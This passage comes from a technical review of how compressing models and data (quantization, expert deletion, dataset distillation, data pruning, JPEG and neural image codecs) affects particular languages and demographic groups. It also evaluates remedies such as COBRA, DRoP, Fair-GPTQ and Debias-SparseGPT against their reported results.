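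Gains in accuracy were small. On a test of general knowledge in five languages, the average rose from 48.9% with English data to 50.2% with the ten-language set, each with a standard error of about 1.1 points. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the average stayed at 45.5%. Chimoto and colleagues say that the perplexity gains extend to practical tasks, but these results are too imprecise to confirm that.

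Marie and Fujita found that Bengali calibration data helped Llama 3.1 8B at 2 bits but changed its translation scores by at most 0.2 points at 4 bits. They used the same family of methods as Borgersen and Goodwin, who found no benefit from Norwegian data. So the language of the calibration data seems to matter most when a method relies heavily on that data or discards a lot of information.

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has dozens or hundreds of small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Developers can shrink such a model by deleting whole experts, which is an extreme form of compression. Rasymas and Kvedaras used a method that runs calibration text through the model and scores each expert by how much weight the router gives it and how large its output is, averaged over the tokens it receives. It then deletes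 the lowest-scoring experts. If the calibration text is in English, an expert that matters mainly for Lithuanian may score low and be deleted.

Researchers deleted a quarter or half of the experts in four models with 26 to 35 billion weights, then asked the same 900 reading questions in English and Lithuanian. When they deleted a quarter of the experts and used English calibration data, accuracy fell by a median of 1.7 points in English and 21.4 in Lithuanian. One model kept 93.3% accuracy in English, but its Lithuanian accuracy fell from 89.9% to 22.3%, slightly below chance. The table shows how many more points Lithuanian lost than English, on average.

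| Calibration text | A quarter of experts deleted | Half of experts deleted |
|---|---|---|
| English | 23.5 | 30.6 |
| Lithuanian | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Half English, half Lithuanian | 5.6 | 6.2 |

Some of the calibration text came from European Parliament debates that exist in both languages, so its subject matter was the same. This is strong evidence that the language itself caused the difference. Lithuanian calibration did not hurt English comprehension, though the models became slightly worse at predicting English text. The figures for half of the experts are harder to interpret, because a small gap can also mean that a model failed in both languages, as one of the four models often did.

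Calibrating on English and calibrating on Lithuanian kept 90% to 94% of the same experts, so the damage came from a small number of deletions. In the last layers, 55% to 72% of the expert selections for Lithuanian tokens go to eight experts, compared with 19% to 39% for English. Deleting even a few of the eight can leave the model unable to use Lithuanian. This may be why earlier studies of widely spoken languages, which Rasymas and Kvedaras review, largely found English calibration good enough.

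### Corrections for each language

Changing the calibration data requires compressing the model again, which is impossible with only the quantized version. Thomas instead adds a small correction to each layer of the finished 3-bit model, with a separate set for every language. The correction reduces the layer's input to two numbers, much as PCA would, and uses them to adjust the layer's output. Each set takes under 20 minutes to train on 256 text samples and adds 0.12% to the number of weights. Using the corrections requires identifying the language the user is writing in.

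The corrections recovered much more of the loss in perplexity than of the loss in accuracy. The table shows the share recovered, averaged over eight languages other than English.

| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.1% | 17% |

In Korean, for instance, quantization raised Qwen's perplexity from 8.0 to 27.9, and the correction lowered it to 13.0. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 28.1% and recovered to only 35.9% with the correction. A developer who checked only perplexity would think the correction had repaired most of the damage.

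One possible reason is that Thomas trained the corrections on web text and measured perplexity on more text from the same source. Some of the improvement may come from learning the style of that text, and the same training might also have lowered the original model's perplexity. Thomas did not test this. A rival method that calculates its correction directly from the rounding errors, without any text, recovered a larger share of Qwen's accuracy loss (13.0%) than of its perplexity loss (5.5%).

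Thomas's other explanation is that Llama's largest errors occur in the early and middle layers, and later layers build on them before a correction can undo them. Correcting only the first half of Llama's layers improved perplexity more than correcting all of them, but the share of accuracy recovered fell from 17% to 9.5%. The perplexity figures from this experiment are hard to trust because the paper reports that, for Chinese, correcting every layer of Llama recovered 76.4% of the loss in one table and 21.8% in another, apparently with the same settings.

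Separate corrections for each language also had little advantage over a shared one. They recovered 65.4% of the perplexity loss in four languages, compared with 64.6% for a single correction trained on a mixture of the four. Arabic did 9 points better with its own correction, but French did 16 points worse. In a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, separate corrections recovered only 8.5% of the accuracy lost outside English, although Korean gained 4.7 points.

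## Experiments on compressed training sets and compressed images

Developers can compress data as well as models, either by shrinking a training set or by storing each image in fewer bits. If compression removes most of the information that distinguishes a group, every model that uses the compressed data may do worse on that group, and nobody can recover that information without the original data.

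### How distribution matching works

Distribution matching, one of the simplest methods of dataset distillation, creates the synthetic images for one class at a time. To distill the zeros in a collection of handwritten digits, a program does the following:

1. It creates, say, ten images of random noise and labels them "0".
2. It passes real zeros and the ten synthetic images through a network with random weights, which turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding.
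3. It averages the embeddings of the real images, and separately those of the synthetic images.
4. It changes the synthetic pixels slightly to reduce the squared distance between the two averages.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 thousands of times, with new random weights.

The average of the real images is the target, and larger groups have more influence on it, much as they do on the directions that PCA keeps. Suppose 90% of the zeros are red and 10% are green. If the red zeros' average embedding is at 0 on some scale and the green zeros' is at 10, the target is at 1. That is 1 unit from the red average and 9 from the green. For any two groups,

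distance from group A's average to the target = share of group B × distance between the two averages

This doesn't fully explain why small groups can disappear, because nine red synthetic zeros and one green one would match the target exactly. But ten reddish images could also match it, and the method doesn't favor the set that includes a green zero. If only 5% of the zeros are green, their proportional share of ten images is half an image.

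### Colored digits

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Bias in Dataset Distillation*, colored handwritten digits so that 95% of the images of each digit shared one color. They then tested networks on digits with random colors, where a network that relied on color would fail. The bias lowered accuracy by about 4 points when a network trained on all the images, but by more than 50 points when it trained on ten distilled images per digit, with each of three distillation methods. The images from distribution matching included no digits in an unusual color. Distillation also amplified a bias in pictures of clothing, where each type of clothing usually had one particular background.

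Lu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Bias on Dataset Distillation*, varied the strength of the bias. The table shows accuracy with 50 distilled images per digit. Gradient matching adjusts the distilled images until training on them would change a network's weights in the same way as training on the real ones. The version shown here also crops, flips and otherwise alters the images.

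| Share of digits in the usual color | 0% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 95.2% | 8.9% |
| Gradient matching | 98.1% | 97.3% | 95.3% | 84.3% | 1.4% |
| Distribution matching | 97.4% | 94.0% | 74.2% | 12.9% | 6.5% |

The results depend heavily on the method. At 95%, distribution matching left almost nothing but color for a network to learn, while gradient matching preserved much of the shape information. In a similar test, Cui and colleagues found an accuracy of 23.8% with distribution matching and 68.5% with gradient matching.

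Both teams also tested photographs in which each class usually had its own kind of corruption, such as blur, noise or fog. This bias reduced accuracy less when models were trained on distilled data than on the full data. Cui and colleagues call this suppression, and suggest that distillation blends many images, so the corruptions partly cancel out. In Lu and colleagues' version, however, distribution matching had much less accuracy to lose, because it reached only 52.3% without bias, compared with 73.8% for the full data. At 95% bias the two were almost equal, at 38.2% and 37.3%. Distillation had a clear advantage only when every training image followed the pattern (36.7% compared with 24.6%).

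### Giving unusual images more weight

Cui and colleagues reduced the bias, without needing color labels, by replacing the plain average of the real images with a weighted one. They first trained a separate network that places images with the same biased feature close together. They then used kernel density estimation to estimate how crowded the area around each image is, and gave images in crowded areas less weight. The many red zeros form a dense cluster, so each counts for less than a green zero.

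With 50 images per digit and 5% of the digits in unusual colors, reweighting raised accuracy from 23.8% to 91.5%. Distilling a set with random colors gave 97.2%, so reweighting recovered most of the accuracy lost to the color bias. Correcting the bias after distillation worked less well, with the better of two existing methods for training on biased data reaching 53.7%, probably because the distilled digits had few or no unusual colors left to learn from.

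An image can also be far from the others because it is mislabeled or of poor quality, and this method may give such images extra weight. On clothing images without added bias, reweighting lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 84.5%.

### Imbalance and separation between groups

Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, argue that the harm comes from two factors acting together: unequal group sizes and differences between the groups' embeddings. They extend the two-group formula to any number of groups:

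distance from group A's average to the target ≤ the sum, over every other group, of (that group's share × its distance from A)

If the groups have the same average embedding, every distance is zero and unequal sizes do no harm. If the averages differ, a small group tends to be far from the target because the other groups' shares are large. The bound covers only average embeddings, so it doesn't limit how many errors a model trained on the distilled images will make.

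The researchers tested each factor on photographs of objects and animals. Their measure is the largest gap between any two groups in the share of a single class that a network recognizes. In the first test, the groups were color and grayscale images, and they varied the share of each class that belonged to its larger group. In the second, they fixed that share at 80% and altered images to make the groups look more different.

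| | Largest gap, all images | Largest gap, distribution matching |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group is 60% of each class | 14.1 points | 27.1 points |
| Larger group is 85% of each class | 52.6 points | 78.5 points |
| Groups look the same | 0 points | 0 points |
| Groups differ slightly | 27.3 points | 46.1 points |
| Groups differ greatly | 59.0 points | 74.9 points |

Both factors widened the gap, which is consistent with the bound. But the strongest alterations, which included noise, rotation and inverted colors, also made the images harder to recognize, and accuracy with the full data fell from 86.8% to 62.9%. Part of the wider gap may therefore come from this difficulty rather than from separation.

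Their remedy, COBRA, replaces the target with a barycenter, a central point that doesn't depend on the groups' sizes. In the main tests, the barycenter is the average of the groups' averages. In the example with red and green zeros, the target would move from 1 to 5, which is equally far from both groups.

With more than two groups, the new target may not be equally far from all of them. If three groups have averages at 0, 1 and 10, the target is at about 3.7, which is 6.3 from the third group but only 3.7 and 2.7 from the other two. Moslemi and colleagues criticize sampling the groups equally for this reason, but their default target has the same weakness. They prove that COBRA doesn't increase the largest distance as long as switching back to the size-weighted target wouldn't move the target towards the group furthest from COBRA's.

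### From colored digits to people

Moslemi and colleagues also tested networks that classify people by age, using two collections of face photographs. In UTKFace, the groups are four racial categories. In BFFHQ, the groups are men and women, and its creators chose the photographs so that 99.5% of the young people are women and 99.5% of the older people are men. For distribution matching with 50 images per class, the table gives the largest gap, with accuracy in parentheses.

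| Data | All images | Distilled | Distilled with COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 10.1 points (97.7%) | 100 points (59.6%) | 8.1 points (96.9%) |
| UTKFace | 43.6 points (83.3%) | 53.5 points (72.3%) | 35.0 points (74.8%) |
| BFFHQ | 64.0 points (72.7%) | 60.3 points (62.9%) | 15.1 points (72.5%) |

The paper says that distillation amplifies any bias in the original data, but its results for faces are mixed. Across four distillation methods and three sizes of distilled set, the gap was wider than with the full data in 11 of 12 cases on UTKFace but only 1 of 12 on BFFHQ. In two cases, one on each dataset, the gap was small only because the networks did little better than guessing.

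The colored digits therefore show how distillation can erase a group, but they are a poor guide to how much it will harm people. A network trained on all the digits classifies unusually colored ones well, so distillation can lower accuracy on them a lot. On the face photographs, networks trained on all the images already had large gaps. Race was also much less closely tied to age in UTKFace than color was to the digits. With distribution matching, the gap on UTKFace widened by 5 to 11 points, depending on the number of synthetic images. This estimate is rough because the test had only about 100 photographs for each combination of race and age class.

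Remedies that work on digits may also help less with faces. Cui and colleagues' reweighting raised accuracy on BFFHQ from 63.9% to 65.6% with 50 images per class, and by 6.2 points at most. COBRA narrowed the gaps much more, but it requires a group label for each person. The networks trained on all the images did not use these labels, so their wider gaps don't show that distilled data are inherently fairer.

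### Keeping a subset of real examples

Developers can also keep a small subset of the real images, often called a coreset, instead of creating synthetic ones. One way to choose the subset is data pruning, which deletes training examples, unlike the pruning in earlier sections, which deletes a network's weights. Developers train a preliminary network, use it to score how useful each example is, and delete the examples with the lowest scores.

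*DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared several scoring rules. Forgetting counts how often the network misclassifies an example it had previously classified correctly. GraNd measures the length of each example's gradient early in training. Dynamic Uncertainty measures how much the probability of the right answer fluctuates during training.

These rules score examples one by one, so they can leave some classes with too few. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Dynamic Uncertainty left some classes with no examples when it kept 10% of the data. It tended to delete more from classes that were already hard to recognize. Its average accuracy was still arguably the best of the rules, which is possible because each class counts for only 1% of the average.

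DRoP, proposed by Vysogorets and colleagues, gives each class a quota proportional to the preliminary network's error rate on that class, then fills the quota with randomly chosen examples. If two classes had 1,000 images each and error rates of 10% and 40%, keeping half of the images would mean keeping 200 from the first class and 800 from the second. If a quota is larger than the class, DRoP keeps the whole class and divides the excess quota among the other classes.

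The table shows accuracy after deleting half of CIFAR-100.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 70.0% | 35.8% |
| Random deletion | 64.8% | 30.1% |
| Forgetting | 65.2% | 34.0% |
| GraNd | 58.5% | 31.7% |
| DRoP | 63.7% | 45.3% |

Compared with random deletion, DRoP raised accuracy on the worst class by about 15 points and lowered average accuracy by only about one. Its worst-class accuracy was also 9.5 points higher than that from training on all the data, but this figure is noisy because each class had only 50 test images and worst-class accuracy is the lowest of 100 results. On two other image collections, deleting half the data with DRoP also gave higher worst-class accuracy than training on all of it, but by only 1 to 2 points.

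A simplified model helps explain how deleting data can narrow the gap between classes' error rates. Suppose a classifier separates two equally common classes by applying a threshold to one measurement, which varies twice as much in one class as in the other. The threshold with the best average accuracy misclassifies 4.8% of the less varied class and 12.1% of the more varied one. If the developer randomly deletes half of the less varied class, the best threshold for the remaining data shifts, and both error rates become 9.1%. The average error rises slightly, from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

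Deleting the most typical examples of each class would also remove more examples from the less varied class, but it would not move the threshold, because all the examples near it would remain. This may be why choosing examples at random within each class works better than keeping the hardest ones.

DRoP can also set quotas for groups within classes. Vysogorets and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds, most of which show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose to about the level of more complicated methods that use all the data. They didn't compare groups of people, which would require each person's group label.

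### JPEG compression and face recognition

Compressing individual images can also affect groups differently. JPEG, a common format for photographs, first separates brightness from color. By default it then stores one color value for each block of four pixels, a step called chroma subsampling, because people notice changes in color less than changes in brightness. Finally, it represents small blocks of the image as sums of simple patterns and rounds the amount of each pattern, more coarsely at lower quality settings.

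Yucer, Poyser and colleagues (2022), in *Does lossy image compression affect racial bias within face recognition?*, measured how often a face recognition network correctly judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Guessing would be right half the time. They grouped faces by visible features, including skin type on a six-point scale from lightest to darkest, instead of by race. They compressed the test photographs at quality settings of 95, 15, 10 and 5 out of 100. The last column shows results when the network had also trained on photographs compressed at quality 5.

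| Feature | Original | Quality 15 | Quality 10 | Quality 5 | Quality 5, compressed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin type 2 | 96.3% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 68.5% | 85.9% |
| Skin type 3 | 94.0% | 86.1% | 81.0% | 67.1% | 79.9% |
| Skin type 5 | 94.9% | 86.0% | 80.2% | 60.3% | 77.0% |
| Skin type 6 | 94.8% | 86.6% | 79.4% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
| Monolid eyes | 93.3% | 83.4% | 77.3% | 63.2% | 77.0% |
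| Other eyes | 94.4% | 86.7% | 81.1% | 65.3% | 78.6% |

According to the abstract, compression had a more pronounced effect on darker skin, "by up to 34.55%". That figure is the total fall in accuracy for skin type 5 at quality 5, not the difference between groups. Accuracy for skin type 2 fell by 27.9 points at that setting, so type 5 lost about 7 points more. Few people would choose a setting as low as 5 for ordinary photographs. At quality 15, the difference was about 2.5 points, and at quality 95 compression had almost no effect.

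Training on compressed photographs raised accuracy for every feature at quality 5, but it didn't narrow the gap between skin types 2 and 5, which was 8.1 points without such training and 9.0 with it.

Part of the harm comes from the loss of color detail. When Yucer and colleagues turned off chroma subsampling, which discards some of that detail, the false match rate (how often the network mistakes two different people for the same person) varied less between features. The variation fell by 16% in one version of the experiment and 11% in another.

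### Neural codecs

JPEG applies fixed rules, whereas a neural codec learns from training images what to preserve. One network, the encoder, turns an image into a short list of numbers, which the codec rounds and stores. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. The two networks train together to minimize

distortion + λ × number of bits

where a larger λ gives smaller files and less accurate images.

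*Gone With the Bits* (Qiu, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) tested nine neural codecs on face photographs of 64 × 64 pixels, at rates from 0.01 to 0.70 bits per pixel. At 0.02 bits per pixel, a face takes up about 80 bits, compared with about 98,000 in an uncompressed color image, so the decoder has to fill in most of the face from patterns in its training data.

Standard measures of distortion were almost the same for African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. These measures combine errors across the whole image, so, like the reconstruction error in PCA, they don't show whether a particular feature has survived. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to recognize features such as skin type and eye shape in the rebuilt images. At low bit rates, the skin type classifier became much less accurate on African faces, which often looked lighter than in the originals. Its accuracy on other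 groups changed little. Accuracy on eye shape fell mainly for Asian faces.

Some of the measured bias came from the classifier. When the researchers only blurred the original photographs, the classifier assigned over 30% of the African faces to a much lighter skin type, but made similar errors on at most 6% of the faces in other groups. To check the results, the researchers asked people to label faces that one codec had compressed to about 0.02 bits per pixel. People's accuracy on the skin type of African faces fell by 32%. This was less than the classifier's drop, but it confirms that the codec itself had changed how the faces looked.

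No type of codec was best for every group. Codecs based on diffusion, a technique common in image generators, had the largest bias for skin type and the smallest for eye shape. A codec trained with a second network that learns to distinguish real images from rebuilt ones had the opposite pattern.

### Whether balanced training data removes the effect

Balanced training data did not remove the effect in either study. Yucer and colleagues' results in the table above come from a network trained on 28,000 people, 7,000 from each of four racial groups. They also trained a network on an unbalanced collection. At quality 5, compression raised the average false match rate for pairs involving skin type 5 by 16.06 points with one collection and 17.69 with the other. The paper's text and figure captions are inconsistent about which increase belongs to which collection, but the difference is small either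 way. The two networks also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance.

Qiu and colleagues trained codecs on two racially balanced collections of faces. Training on one reduced the bias at intermediate bit rates but not below about 0.1 bits per pixel. Training on the other didn't help and sometimes made the bias worse, possibly because its faces had more varied poses or because some features were still rare within each racial group.

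To test the second explanation, they trained a codec only on African faces, and it still made some of them too light. In a related collection, 58% of African faces have skin type 5 and 39% have type 6, the darkest, so a codec may favor the more common type even within one racial group. Training only on faces with skin type 6 preserved skin color better, although the classifier still assigned 30% of them to type 3. These results confirm that the training data affect skin color in the rebuilt images, but a codec trained on a single skin type would probably distort the color of other skin types.

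## Trials of compression methods designed to protect subgroups

Testing a remedy can also help identify a cause. If a group's extra errors disappear when a developer changes the compression method but keeps the model the same size, the compressed model must have had enough capacity to avoid them. For example, calibrating on ten languages instead of English removed more than half of the rise in perplexity, with the model still at 4 bits. A failed remedy is much weaker evidence, because a better one might exist.

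A trial of a protective compression method needs the subgroup's scores on three models: the original, an ordinary compressed version, and a protected version of the same size. If these scores are 80%, 70% and 76%, the method has prevented 60% of the loss from compression. If the third score is 90%, the method has also reduced errors that compression didn't cause. That may be welcome, but it makes the result less useful for explaining why compression did harm.

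### Limiting how far each group falls behind

Hashemizadeh and colleagues set a limit on how much more accuracy any group can lose than the data set as a whole. They define a group's excess accuracy gap as

fall in the group's accuracy − fall in overall accuracy

If pruning lowers overall accuracy by 2 points, from 90% to 88%, and one group's accuracy by 7 points, from 80% to 73%, that group's gap is 7 − 2 = 5 points. The method is designed to keep every group's gap within a tolerance, such as 2 points, as the pruned network trains further.

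The rule compares the pruned network with the original, so it isn't designed to remove differences that existed before pruning. Tran and colleagues' penalty, by contrast, pushes all groups towards the same loss. The rule also doesn't protect overall accuracy, because every gap would be zero if pruning lowered each group's accuracy by 20 points.

To enforce the rule, the program gives each group a multiplier that starts at zero. It removes the smallest remaining weights once per pass through the data for the first 15 passes, and repeats these steps for each batch of training images:

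1. It estimates each group's accuracy gap.
2. It raises the group's multiplier if the gap is above the tolerance and lowers it if the gap is below, but never to less than zero.
3. It adjusts the weights to reduce the overall loss plus a penalty for each group. The penalty is the group's multiplier times the amount by which its loss has risen more than the overall loss.

The third step uses loss rather than accuracy because accuracy has no slope for the program to follow. A multiplier in effect gives its group more weight in training. If a group makes up 10% of the data and its multiplier is 0.5 while all the others are zero, it counts for 55% of the training objective.

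The first step is difficult for small groups. A batch of 128 images contains only two or three from a group that makes up 2% of the data, so the group's measured accuracy might jump from 0% to 100% between batches. Hashemizadeh and colleagues therefore record whether the model's most recent predictions for each group were right or wrong, and calculate the group's accuracy from those records.

The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the constrained version at the same sparsity. The groups are combinations of race and sex in UTKFace, races in FairFace (another collection of face photographs) and the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Each figure is an average over five runs.

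| Data and sparsity | Method | Training accuracy | Largest gap, training | Test accuracy | Largest gap, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, 90% | Ordinary | 98.1% | 10.0 | 79.6% | 3.1 |
| | Constrained | 96.2% | 1.0 | 80.2% | 2.3 |
| UTKFace, 92.5% | Ordinary | 95.1% | 30.7 | 79.2% | 3.6 |
| | Constrained | 93.4% | 2.3 | 79.5% | 3.3 |
| FairFace, 99% | Ordinary | 76.1% | 2.3 | 65.2% | 2.1 |
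| | Constrained | 76.2% | 1.8 | 65.2% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 92.5% | Ordinary | 99.8% | 3.0 | 64.9% | 14.3 |
| | Constrained | 99.6% | 1.6 | 64.8% | 13.8 |

The method clearly works on the training photographs. In UTKFace at 92.5% sparsity, it gave an overall accuracy 1.7 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning did, but it made the largest fall in any group's accuracy about 27 points smaller. The two networks have the same number of weights, so most of the disparity on those photographs was avoidable.

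On new images, the improvements are no larger than the variation between runs.

The method fails on new images partly because large networks nearly memorize their training data. On CIFAR-100, the pruned network classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, so the rule had almost nothing to correct, although one class had fallen far behind on new images. On UTKFace, by contrast, the gap was 30.7 points in training and only 3.6 in testing. Hashemizadeh and colleagues suggest that the pruned network fitted the larger groups at the expense of the smaller ones. The original network may also have memorized the smaller groups' photographs, in which case pruning removed information that was never useful for new faces.

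The other reason is chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class. Suppose pruning changes whether the network is right on a fifth of the images, at random and equally often in each direction. A class's accuracy would typically move by about 4.5 points, and the worst-hit of the 100 classes would lose about 11, even though pruning had the same effect on every class apart from chance. Much of the 14-point gap could therefore be noise, which no rule applied during training can remove. Developers could enforce the rule on images kept out of training, but a small group has few images to spare.

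Selecting a network by its average accuracy widened the largest test gap in all four comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. On UTKFace at 90% sparsity, when the researchers kept the version with the highest test accuracy from ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 79.6% to 81.0%, but the largest test gap rose from 3.1 to 6.9 points.

### Distillation as a remedy and a cause

Developers can also train the pruned network to imitate the original, a method called distillation. *Simon Says* (Blakeney, Huish and colleagues, 2021) used it to reduce bias in pruned networks. Training penalizes the pruned network when its probabilities differ from the original's on any image, including those from rare groups. This doesn't require group labels, but it can only help a group that the original network classified well.

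Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher's pet*, found that distillation can harm some subgroups, such as classes with few examples. They traced the harm to the teacher's errors, which the student learns and amplifies.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A teacher that has seen few images of a rare class might give one of them a 40% probability of belonging to that class and a 60% probability of belonging to a common one. Students usually train on a mixture of the label and the teacher's output:

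| Weight on the teacher | Target for the rare class (right) | Target for the common class (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 46% | 54% |

When the teacher's output has a weight of 90%, the student learns to give the wrong answer even though the label is right. To prevent this, Lukasik and colleagues reduce the teacher's influence on subgroups where it is less reliable. On several image datasets, this improved results for those subgroups and kept the gain in overall accuracy. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026), which is about a teacher's systematic errors in general rather than errors on groups of people, points out that common fixes of this kind still train the student to imitate the teacher.

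Experiments on language and speech also found harm from distillation. *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021) reports that distilled versions of BERT lost more accuracy on unusual test data than on data resembling their training set. They were less robust by this measure than two comparison models made without distillation. In *On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (2024), distillation generally increased gender bias in the models' internal representations of speech and reduced age bias. The size of the distilled model made no significant difference, which suggests that the change in bias came from the training method rather than a lack of capacity.

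These results don't rule out distillation as a remedy for pruning. A pruned network keeps many of the original's weights, whereas distillation often trains a student with a different design. But in both cases the student can learn the teacher's errors, so developers should measure the teacher's accuracy on each group before distilling.

### Adding sentence pairs to quantization

GPTQ, the quantization method described earlier, rounds a layer's weights so that its outputs on calibration text change as little as possible. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025), in *Fair-GPTQ*, calibrate on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "She is good at math" and "He is good at math". Their method minimizes

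(change in output for sentence 1)² + (change in output for sentence 2)² + α × (difference between the two new outputs)²

The last term is new, and its weight, α, is usually 0.1. The term penalizes any difference between the two sentences, including one the original model already had.

Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues (2026), in *Debias-SparseGPT*, use similar pairs for pruning. SparseGPT, the method they extend, chooses which weights to remove and adjusts the others to compensate. Their version minimizes

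½ (change for sentence 1)² + ½ (change for sentence 2)² + (change in the difference between them)²

This penalizes only a difference that pruning creates or removes. Suppose a layer originally outputs 5.0 for one sentence and 3.0 for the other. The last three columns show the value that each method tries to minimize:

| Outputs after compression | Difference | SparseGPT | Debias-SparseGPT | Fair-GPTQ |
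|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 and 3.0 (unchanged) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 5.2 and 3.2 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 5.2 and 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 4.9 and 3.1 | 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

SparseGPT rates the second and third rows equally. Debias-SparseGPT, the only one of these methods designed purely to undo what compression did, rates the second much higher because the difference hasn't changed there. Fair-GPTQ rates the last row higher than even the unchanged outputs, because it is designed to make the model less biased than the original.

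### Results for Fair-GPTQ

The main test was UnQover, a set of questions about two people or groups. The text never gives the answer, so the right answer is always "unknown", and guessing would get a third of the questions right. All the compressed models in the table use 4 bits and run at the same speed with either method.

| Model | UnQover, original | UnQover, GPTQ | UnQover, Fair-GPTQ | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, GPTQ | Perplexity, Fair-GPTQ |
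|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 30.1% | 14.0% | 26.7% | 6.99 | 7.37 | 7.38 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 35.6% | 33.3% | 58.9% | 5.75 | 5.88 | 6.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.1% | 71.7% | 73.6% | 7.14 | 7.59 | 8.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.7% | 70.1% | 77.8% | 9.52 | 9.98 | 10.76 |
| OPT 6.7B | 34.6% | 32.1% | 36.3% | 10.24 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.9% | 27.6% | 26.7% | 5.50 | 5.65 | 6.28 |

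The Llama results are the best evidence about causes. GPTQ cut Llama's score by 16 points, and Fair-GPTQ recovered 79% of that loss at the same size and almost the same perplexity. Most of the loss on this test was therefore avoidable, although even the original model did slightly worse than guessing.

The larger gain for Mistral 7B Instruct is much weaker evidence about compression. GPTQ had lowered the model's score by only 2.3 points, so most of the 25.6-point gain must come from changing how the original model behaved. The same is true of Qwen3 8B, whose score had risen under ordinary quantization.

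In five of the six models, the new penalty also raised perplexity more than ordinary 4-bit rounding did. For OPT, rounding added 0.59 and the penalty added another 2.38. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, were 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points lower than with GPTQ.

A stronger penalty doesn't always help. In Mistral 7B Instruct, an α of 0.25 raised the UnQover score to 75.5%, but an α of 0.5 lowered it to 39.5% and reduced HellaSwag accuracy to 54.8%. Developers would therefore have to tune α for each model.

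Proskurina and colleagues tested whether the pairs themselves mattered by repeating the process on a small OPT model with pairs that did not contrast a stereotype with its opposite. The CrowS-Pairs stereotype score barely changed, from 65.5 with ordinary GPTQ to 64.6. When they mixed up the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences at random, one version scored 47.9, close to the ideal of 50, but its perplexity was over 15,000, which means it could no longer predict English.

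### Results for Debias-SparseGPT

When the researchers set one of every four weights to zero, Debias-SparseGPT had almost the same perplexity as SparseGPT, within 0.02 in the three models below. BBQ here includes only questions whose right answer is "unknown".

| Model | BBQ, original | BBQ, SparseGPT | BBQ, Debias-SparseGPT | UnQover, original | UnQover, SparseGPT | UnQover, Debias-SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
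| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.4% | 67.1% | 70.7% | 30.1% | 35.6% | 60.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.6% | 37.0% | 37.9% | 17.4% | 17.8% | 21.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.3% | 85.4% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 70.6% | 74.4% |

On BBQ, the method recovered 39% of Llama's loss, about 20% of Vicuna's and all of Qwen's small loss. Llama's 25-point gain on UnQover again did not reverse a loss, because ordinary pruning had already raised that score. Llama's confidence in its correct UnQover answers was much lower than Qwen's, and the researchers suggest that this made Llama's answers easier to change.

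A stricter pruning pattern gave worse results. Some graphics processors run faster if exactly two of every four weights are zero, and this pattern raised Qwen's speed from 27.5 to 73.1 tokens per second. The table compares this pattern with removing half of the weights without a fixed pattern.

| Version of Qwen 2.5 7B | UnQover | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.2% | 68.7% |
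| SparseGPT, any half of the weights | 78.4% | 62.2% |
| SparseGPT, two of every four | 28.5% | 50.4% |
| Debias-SparseGPT, two of every four | 24.9% | 48.2% |
| SparseGPT, two of every four, with dialogues | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Debias-SparseGPT, two of every four, with dialogues | 47.3% | 54.2% |

The second and third rows have the same sparsity, but their UnQover scores differ by 50 points, so the damage depends on where the zeros are and can't be explained by their number. With the stricter pattern, Debias-SparseGPT initially did worse than SparseGPT on UnQover, although it did slightly better on BBQ. The claim in the paper's abstract that the method consistently reduces bias at all three levels of pruning is therefore too strong.

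For the last two rows, 256 general dialogues were added to the calibration data, which had consisted only of short sentences about stereotypes. The dialogues raised SparseGPT's UnQover score by 14 points, more than the further 4.8 points gained from the fairness term in Debias-SparseGPT. The best version still scored 26 points below the original model.

### Keeping selected weights at 16 bits

Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, leave some weights unrounded. They score each weight by

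sensitivity to a fairness loss − β × sensitivity to ordinary text prediction

The fairness loss is the difference between the model's losses on a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation of the same text. A weight's sensitivity is the average squared gradient, so it is large if a small change to the weight would change the loss a lot. The researchers add a similar score for safety, based on harmful requests, and keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits. AWQ rounds the rest to 4 bits.

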